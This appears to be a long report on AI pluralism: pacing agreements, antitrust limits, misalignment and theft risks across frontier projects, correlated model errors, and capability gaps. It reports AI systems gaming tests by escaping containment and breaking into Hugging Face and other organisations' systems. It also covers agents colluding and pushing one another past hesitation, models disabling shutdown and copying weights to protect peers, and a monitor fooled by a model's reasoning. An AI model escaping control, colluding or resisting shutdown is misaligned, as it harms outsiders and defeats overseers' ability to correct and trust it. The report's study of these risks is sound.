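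Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Two companies have taken steps toward this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Under these agreements, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

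Neither company set up these arrangements to enforce a limit on speed, and a long delay in publication would bring back part of the problem. For pacing, an evaluator would need to report quickly whether the company's best internal model has passed the agreed level. Rivals would not need to know how the model works.

### What companies and the US government have done

Anthropic made the most explicit offer to slow down in its essay "When AI Builds Itself", published on 4 June 2026. It warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors with little human involvement, and wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and outsiders could verify that they had.

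The essay also stated that a serious pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. None of these arrangements existed in June, so the offer did not commit Anthropic to any immediate action. But it gave competitors and governments a public statement they could hold the company to if they ever met the conditions.

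On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

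The subject had become more urgent a few weeks earlier, when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

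The US government has been much less willing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause," arguing that China would not. Officials did hold up individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. But an order to one company changes which company is ahead, and restrictions on release don't necessarily slow research inside the companies.

#### The White House Accord of 29 September

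The five American frontier companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company undertook to set up four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
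- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although its text acknowledges that Congress might later make the steps law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the signatories described it as "morally binding". According to Reuters, deadlines were set only on 3 December, with the auditors and internal teams due by the end of that month and minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

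The Accord sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race even if every company complied, because each would gain as much as before from winning. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies more careful at whatever speed they choose.

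The audits could also become part of a system for pacing AI development. An auditor who already examines a company's internal models could check whether they stay within a limit, if one existed. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a company might not learn from them whether its competitors were holding back.

### What American antitrust law allows

An agreement among competitors to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to fix prices or restrict output are the standard examples, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing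 products.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the design of the arrangement makes a large difference. He draws on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are told and stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger.

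| Arrangement | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because the law requires an agreement |
| Companies develop safety standards or do qualifying joint research | Rule of reason, under Justice Department guidance |
| Each company separately hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
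| Companies formally agree to pause together | Serious risk that a court treats it as illegal per se |
| A statute orders every company to stop at a set level of capability | Little risk, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause effective would also help to prove an antitrust case against the companies. A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement between competitors.

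The companies also could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general can sue even if the president and other federal officials support the agreement.

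Joint safety work that doesn't restrict anyone's products is much easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, exchange of safety methods, shared computing for safety work and common technical standards. Even these could cause trouble if companies used them to exchange commercially sensitive information, such as prices or release plans. The Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings to set standards, which Gan notes may also raise antitrust concerns.

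#### Proposed exemptions

One proposal is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants any new guidelines to say when a pause would come under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies, though it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

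Congress could protect specified kinds of safety cooperation, as it already does for some joint research, or require developers to stop at defined levels of capability. A requirement would deal with both the legal problem and Gan's, because it would bind companies that preferred not to join. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a requirement. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

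### The charge that joint pacing is a cartel

The antitrust problem reflects suspicion about the companies' motives. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the companies are trapped in ruinous competition. Customers can switch chatbots very easily, so a company that spends billions on a better model may lose them as soon as a rival releases the next one. The companies would all be richer if they competed less, but an open agreement to do so would be illegal. Doctorow suspects that alarm about superintelligence is a way to get the government to permit such an agreement.

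Several facts fit this account. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, three days before it called for the option of a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Established companies could also help write safety rules that newcomers can't afford to meet.

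Motives can be mixed, however. A writer in the Miami Herald observed that a company can believe the risk is real and also notice that a pause favours whoever defines what a responsible pause looks like. One researcher raising the alarm, Jacob Coxon, gave up his job at Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported his assessment. This doesn't prove that their employers are sincere, but it is hard to explain as a plan to raise profits.

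A limit on research would also have different effects from a normal cartel. A cartel makes money by supplying less and charging more. In Gan's model, a common rule frees computing capacity that the companies use to serve customers, so people get more use of existing models while they wait longer for better ones. Gan doesn't claim that customers would be better off overall, because the model has no prices. A rule could still reduce the pressure on companies to compete if they also agreed on prices or used the pause to stop making harmless improvements to their products.

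Whether a limit protects the leaders depends heavily on its form. Gan's common rule makes every company use the same share of its computing for research, which tends to keep them in the same order. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy instead limits the firm at the frontier, which holds back while a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. This rule would benefit pluralism, but a cartel of incumbents would be unlikely to choose it.

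Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced, proposed a version of this in June. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would stop advancing and that no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. But the frontier would stop only until a competitor overtook the leader, and the restriction would then have to move to the new leader. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, and offered the idea as a test of those who say they do.

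Foreign competition is the harder objection for supporters of pacing to answer. According to Doctorow, the best downloadable Chinese models are only four months behind the American frontier. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would catch up and could then go past the limit. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state would have a strong incentive to break an agreement, that nobody could enforce one against a great power, and that an effective one would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

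Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply by proposing a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using existing safe applications. A partial arrangement might also be worthwhile. American companies could slow down by a few months while remaining ahead, although each month would shorten their lead. The objection about surveillance is harder to answer, because an agency that could watch and halt every large computer in the world would itself have the kind of power that pluralism is meant to prevent.

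### Which forms of coordination keep projects independent?

Coordination threatens the projects' independence if it gives one person or office control over several of them. Many forms of coordination avoid this, but some of the most ambitious do not.

| Form of coordination | What each project still decides | Who could gain control over all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests | What to build, how fast, and whether to release it | Hardly anyone, though whoever writes the tests affects what all of them look for |
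| A verified limit on capability or speed | Everything within the limit | An inspector who can change the limit or halt work at will |
| Pooled computing for safety work only | Its own frontier training | Hardly anyone, if each keeps its own chips for training |
| Pooled computing for frontier training | Its designs, as long as it receives computing time | Whoever allocates the computing time |
| One jointly trained frontier model | How to adapt and sell the model | Whoever runs the training |
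| Shared leadership | Nothing of importance | The shared leaders |

Shared tests are the form of cooperation that least threatens rivals' independence. Their main drawback is that companies relying on the same tests may all miss the same fault, so each should keep some tests of its own. When OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, each used its own methods, and neither gained any power over the other's plans.

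Verified limits are more powerful and need more careful design. An inspector who can only confirm that a company is within a published limit has little influence over it. If the same inspector could move the limit, choose which projects to approve or stop work without giving reasons, the companies would in effect answer to a single authority. The country's president might then need to win over only that office. Fixed criteria, a right of appeal to a court and more than one body of inspectors would make this harder. The inspectors would also learn every company's secrets, and one who passed them on could weaken the differences between projects or help a thief.

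Verifying that rival projects are keeping to an agreed speed limit could help slow them down and also make them a better check on one another. A company that wants to dominate the others needs to get far ahead without their noticing, and inspectors enforcing the limit would be looking for that. Inspections would do less to expose a model's secret loyalty, since an inspector could confirm how capable the model is without learning whom it serves.

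Coordination starts to become centralisation when rival companies pool their resources. They can share a computing cluster for testing and lose nothing essential if it fails or its managers turn hostile. But if they train their frontier models on a shared cluster, either event could leave them unable to continue, even if they still had separate owners, brands and research staff. If they also shared a model, the systems they built from it would inherit the same flaws.

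An unusual commitment in OpenAI's charter shows how cooperation can turn into a merger. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. That would end the race between the two and might well make the final stage safer, but it would also leave one fewer independent project just as a single project was about to gain the greatest advantage.

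One way to judge whether projects that slow down together are still rivals is to ask what each would have if it left the arrangement. A company that withdrew from a verified limit might face penalties, but it would keep its chips, researchers and model weights, so it could resist a partner that had cheated or an inspector who had abused his position. If it had instead handed its computing and staff to a joint project, it would leave without the means to compete and could only be a customer. Any agreement to slow down should therefore let each project keep what it would need to compete again, even though this also makes the agreement easier to break.

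## Does each extra project add another chance of misalignment or theft?

Extra projects could add danger even if competition never made anyone hurry. Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might hold one fatal to the civilisation that draws it. Some critics of pluralism apply the image to AI, treating the training of each frontier system as a draw from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. Each project makes its own draws. If one misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent, people should train as few frontier systems as possible and inspect each one before training the next.

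Suppose each project independently has a probability p of producing a dangerously misaligned system. The chance that at least one of n projects does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each project independently has a 10% chance of failing through misalignment or theft, then with three projects there is a 27% chance that at least one fails, but only a 0.1% chance that all do. With five projects, the chance of at least one failure is 41%. Three projects are therefore much more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but much safer if catastrophe requires all of them to fail.

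Full independence is also unrealistic, because the projects train their models in similar ways. In the table, "half shared" means a 5% chance of a common flaw that ruins every project. Each project's own mistakes make up the rest of its 10% risk.

| Projects, each with a 10% risk | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three, independent | 27% | 0.1% |
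| Five, independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three, half shared | 19% | 5% |
| Five, half shared | 28% | 5% |
| Any number with identical flaws | 10% | 10% |

The 10% figure is invented, and pressure to cut safety work could make the risk higher. The number of projects is also a crude measure of the number of chances of failure, because a merged project with everyone's chips might train as many models as the separate companies would have. Merging reduces the number of chances only if the merged project trains fewer models or stops to inspect each one.

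### Can the other projects contain one failure?

In the earlier example of three independent projects, exactly one fails in 24% of cases, and two or more fail in 2.8%. If the other projects can sometimes contain a single failure but never two, and nobody can contain the failure of a lone merged project, then three projects are safer than one only when they contain at least 70% of single failures.

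If half of the risk is shared between projects, that threshold barely changes, falling to 69%, but how often containment works matters less. With independent risks, the chance of catastrophe is 27% if containment never works and 2.8% if single failures are always contained. With half of the risk shared, those figures are 19% and 5.8%. The number of projects therefore has less effect on the danger from misalignment when the projects are more alike.

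Whether containment could work 70% of the time depends on what a misaligned system would attack. Defenders have reasonable prospects in software, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. According to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them. Attackers with similar AI can still break into unrepaired systems. The prospects look worse for biological weapons, since nobody can patch the human body against a new virus. A misaligned system might not need a weapon if it could frighten a few officials into complying.

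Speed matters too. If an aligned system appears three months before a misaligned one, its owners have three months to help secure hospitals, power grids and armies around the world. That might be enough if the misaligned system is only slightly better than today's, but probably not if it far surpasses human experts.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face did this, and began reconstructing the break-in with open-source models, before the two companies were in contact. One of those models was Chinese, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). So another developer's model helped deal with a failure at OpenAI. But OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test, and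 a system trying to keep power would be much harder to remove.

#### One good project might also save the rest

Each extra project also adds another chance of success. If each of five independent projects had a 40% chance of discovering how to align very capable systems, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would. A careful project might also produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems, or show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money.

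Such a discovery only helps if other projects adopt it, and the project that made it might prefer to keep a valuable method to itself. Perhaps only a few hundred people in the world could check a technical argument that a system is aligned, though a regulator that employed some of them might persuade everyone else. The balance probably also changes over time. A good method has time to spread while AI failures are survivable, but once a single system can design weapons that kill millions, one bad project could do its damage before the method reaches it.

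There is some evidence that companies learn from their competitors' failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits OpenAI's disclosure of the July breach with prompting the search that uncovered similar incidents involving Claude. One of them dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A lone project would have had no competitor's accidents to learn from.

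### How often models from different companies make the same mistake

Nobody has seen enough dangerous failures to measure how strongly they are correlated across companies, so researchers have instead compared the mistakes models make on questions with known answers. The errors of Kohli's nine AI judges, for example, overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* made a larger comparison, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. After allowing for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised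 agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

Two of the models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. If they are connected, they would share a technical lineage that outsiders could not have found from the models' labels.

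Shared errors also make models worse at supervising each other. When the researchers had a model grade the other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among the 15 models it tested. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Similarly, having one sound project among several may be of little use if nobody can tell which one it is.

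#### Why comparing models in pairs can mislead

Most of these studies compare two models at a time, which cannot establish how often all the models fail at once. That probability matters most for a safeguard that works as long as one project stays sound. Suppose three projects each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, an eighth of the time or never.

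Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, fail together. All 67 failed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%, and if the failures had been independent, the figure would have been practically zero. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A problem with a wrong official answer would also count as a failure by every model.

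Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. On a mixture of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

#### Where the likeness comes from, and how far diversity helps

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, far below what it found among AI models. It suggests that the models' errors overlap more because the companies train on much of the same internet text, adjust their models with similar human feedback and use the same basic design, the transformer. It did not separate the effects of these three possible causes.

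Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a kind of difference between models that does reduce shared errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink each pair of models' combined answers. Answers built in similar ways compress better together than apart. After allowing for length, meaning and the models' accuracy, pairs that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions.

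When five models voted, groups that Tieman and Markou chose for differences in how the models built their answers gave only about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Differences in what the answers meant did not help after Tieman and Markou controlled for how the answers were built. Two companies' models could therefore have distinct personalities and opinions and still fail together.

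Software experiments have had similar results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the instructions.

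Models can all choose the same tempting wrong answer in law or mathematics without any of them having misaligned goals. But similar data, feedback and design could also produce similar goals, so the table's rows that assume independence probably overstate the chance that at least one project fails and greatly understate the chance that all do.

### Similar faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

The 2026 incidents are more relevant here because AI systems at two companies acted outside their permitted tasks and harmed outsiders.

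OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach to four habits of the models involved: looking for ways to cheat, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The models were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. When the models began exchanging messages, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the models already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring program would require more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

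Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. These incidents also happened during tests of hacking skill, with the usual safeguards turned off. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic identified two faults, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

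So both companies' models pursued a test result in ways that harmed other people. But OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and worked together, while each of Anthropic's worked alone through a connection that was already open. Anthropic also found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence. One Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns from earlier points in the same task.

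An experiment suggests that a common cause is training on tasks where models can cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks of this kind. In simulations based partly on the July breach, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not do so to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI's investigation found that the company's own training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating.

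Any company that trains models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks could have this problem, because some of the tasks will have flaws. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring and found problems in over 10% of the tasks. But the experiment also suggests that a developer's care can make a difference. If Anthropic is right that checking its training tasks prevented worse incidents, each project can reduce this shared flaw for itself.

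The models may have behaved similarly partly because the tests were similar. Both companies had asked their models to hack and had removed the safeguards that normally stop them, so the similarity of the incidents is not conclusive evidence about training. One outside firm had built all four tests in Anthropic's incidents. If several companies hired the same firm, its mistakes could expose all of them at once.

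METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Any company could have left the exercise without explanation, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so the report can't show whether one was much safer than the rest.

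### Could AI systems from rival makers cooperate against people?

Misaligned systems with different goals might still do better by working together than by serving the people who control them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, imagines severely misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries. They might cooperate to disempower both governments. In that case, a second project would not contain the first project's failure, and its system could add weapons and computers to the attack.

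This kind of cooperation does not require friendship or a shared purpose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that self-interested parties who deal with one another repeatedly can, under some conditions, find it best to keep colluding. Two AI systems might agree to divide what they took, as two companies might divide a market. They would need a way to communicate, and each would need a reason to expect the other to keep the agreement.

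The July breach is an example of unplanned cooperation among AI agents. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in unsanctioned communication within a week, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had different tasks and OpenAI had not meant them to communicate, but they divided up work, shared discoveries and sometimes waited for one another's permission to proceed. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because an action looked unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

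That evidence is about copies of one company's models, which presumably understand and trust one another more easily than models from rival companies would. Even these copies interfered with one another and ignored requests to stop. Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in its own incidents.

AI models sometimes act to protect other models, even when nobody has given them that goal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behavior in every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Their methods included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown procedures and copying model weights. Saving one model from shutdown is far less extreme than jointly seizing power, but it is a bad sign for any plan that relies on one AI system to report another.

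Extra projects might instead make an AI takeover less likely, because systems from different makers could expose one another. A misaligned system with unusual goals might lose everything if another system took over, so it would have a reason to warn people, and an aligned system would have an even better one. People would need only one credible warning, so systems plotting a takeover would need every other capable system to join them or stay silent. This benefit depends on the projects' systems really being different.

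A monitor can still be fooled. Anthropic tested whether one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught its incidents. It missed the most serious of the three main ones because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A rival's model might be harder to fool, but the studies of shared errors give reason to doubt it.

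People can make misaligned AI systems more likely to betray each other than to cooperate. They can keep different companies' systems from communicating privately, have one system check another's actions as well as its explanations, and test the checkers with planted violations. These measures become harder when the systems are more capable than their supervisors, and nobody has yet tested whether misaligned systems from rival makers would cooperate.

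### More doors for thieves, or one richer target?

A thief who copies a project's model weights can remove the model's safeguards. If the thief has enough chips to run the model, the theft in effect creates another frontier project that no regulator knows about. A stolen model is harder to contain than a misaligned one, because the other companies cannot make the thief give the copy back.

The simple case for merging is again that fewer projects give thieves fewer chances. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing a merged project's weights. If it has the same chance against each of three separate companies, and their defences are independent, it has an 88% chance of stealing from at least one. If it must divide its spies and hackers among them, its chance against each company might fall to 33%, but its chance of stealing from at least one would still be 70%. Three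 companies would be as safe as the merged project only if each had no more than about a 21% chance of losing its weights.

Companies also vary in how much they care about security, and a thief can target the least secure. Forethought adds that a merged project would have more money than any one company and would probably get the government's best protection, so it expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, other things being equal.

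But a single national project could provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were in place. It could also grow beyond the combined size of the companies it replaced. If three companies with 100 researchers each became a national programme with 1,000, spies would have more people to recruit and more buildings to enter. Forethought is therefore unsure whether merging would make theft more or less likely.

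The paper is somewhat more confident about which attackers better security would stop. Better security keeps out criminal groups and weaker states, which may give up. China has the skill to continue and would have a stronger motive, since it might see theft as its best chance of catching up with a merged American project. Merging is therefore more likely to reduce the spread of dangerous AI to many small actors than to protect the American lead over China.

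Current security is a problem whether there are several projects or one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes cyber and physical weaknesses at the leading American companies that a competent adversary could use to steal their secrets and compromise a national project too. It also considers insiders a major danger, because a foreign government can pressure employees through their families and finances. A merger would combine those employees and systems without making them any safer. An older essay, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale and warned that reaching level 5, the standard needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research.

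Companies have since improved, but doing so took considerable resources. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Separate projects have to duplicate this kind of work, which a merged project would do only once. But the government could give all of them the protection it would give a merged project, or require them to provide it themselves. Forethought thinks companies would probably meet even very strict standards if they had to do so to stay in such a profitable business.

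If every company used the same security system, a flaw in it would expose all their models. But a thief who had taken one model would gain little from taking others that were equally good. Shared security therefore does much less harm to this part of pluralism than shared training does, and how good the security is matters more than whether companies use different systems.

Misalignment and theft can also cause each other. According to OpenAI, its agents broke into Hugging Face during the July breach and also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A misaligned system at one frontier project could attack another project's computers in the same way and steal its weights. One failure might then lead to a second, whereas the urn calculation assumes that failures are independent.

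### Comparing projects at equal capability

The security danger depends much more on what a model can do than on the year, so it can be misleading to compare a merged project with several separate ones on the same date, as arguments about security often do. If merging speeds up development, the merged project will have the better model on any given day, and thieves will try harder to steal it. A fairer comparison would look at each arrangement when it first has a model capable of, say, designing new weapons.

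Suppose a merged project would reach that point in 2028 and separate companies in 2029. Attackers would then be trying to steal equally dangerous AI in both cases, which somewhat weakens the claim that merging provokes stronger attacks. A national project might still attract more attention because it would look like a weapons programme. The extra year would give the separate companies more time to improve their security and alignment methods, but it would also give spies more time to recruit insiders.

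The dates could just as easily be reversed, since bureaucracy or a lack of rivals might slow a merged project down. If merging delays the dangerous model, the merged project gets the extra time to prepare. Comparing the two arrangements at equal capability therefore doesn't favour either one until someone can estimate which would be faster.

The gap between projects also affects how many targets a thief has. If one company reaches the dangerous level a year before the others, a thief who wants such a model can steal it only from that company during that year, however many frontier projects exist. If three companies reach it within weeks of one another, the thief has three targets. A project close enough to the leader to restrain it therefore also has a model worth stealing.

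## Will several projects stay level, or will one pull away?

A rival can defend people against a leading project's AI only if its own AI is nearly as good. At the end of 2026, several projects probably meet that condition. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about two months apart, and the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier in the first half of the year. But companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and a lead of a few months could become a much bigger advantage once AI does most of the research.

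### How far apart the projects are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so it can compare two models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and a 10-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

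The best public score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia's chart of Epoch's figures. That is an average of about 1.2 points a month, which can be used to roughly convert points into months.

Epoch AI had scores for all the main developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Leading model | Score | Epoch's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
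| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 159.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 148.8 to 157.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.7 to 152.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 145.1 to 149.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.8 to 153.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.8 to 147.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 141.0 to 147.2 |

The ranges for the top three overlap, so their order is uncertain. About 9 points separated Google from DeepSeek, or eight months at the average pace.

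The most direct comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The three-point gap equals about eleven weeks of progress at the long-run average pace, or about seven weeks at the faster pace of Anthropic's own releases since June. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

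Which AI leads also depends on the subject. Before the November releases, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. A company that is slightly behind overall may therefore still have the best AI for finding flaws in software or designing a weapon.

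The evidence from late 2026 on the other developers is rougher. Kan and colleagues called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive but overrated improvement. xAI had returned to the leading group by August. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch also found that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, in the first months of 2026. The real gap may be larger, because developers of downloadable models seem to tune them more aggressively for the tests.

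The fall in delay from seven months to four may not be good news for pluralism, because the followers may be no closer in capability. At the frontier's long-run pace, seven months of progress is about 8 points. The frontier was moving faster in early 2026, when four months of progress was 8 points. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two averages cover different models.

Companies have at least stopped holding the lead for long. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

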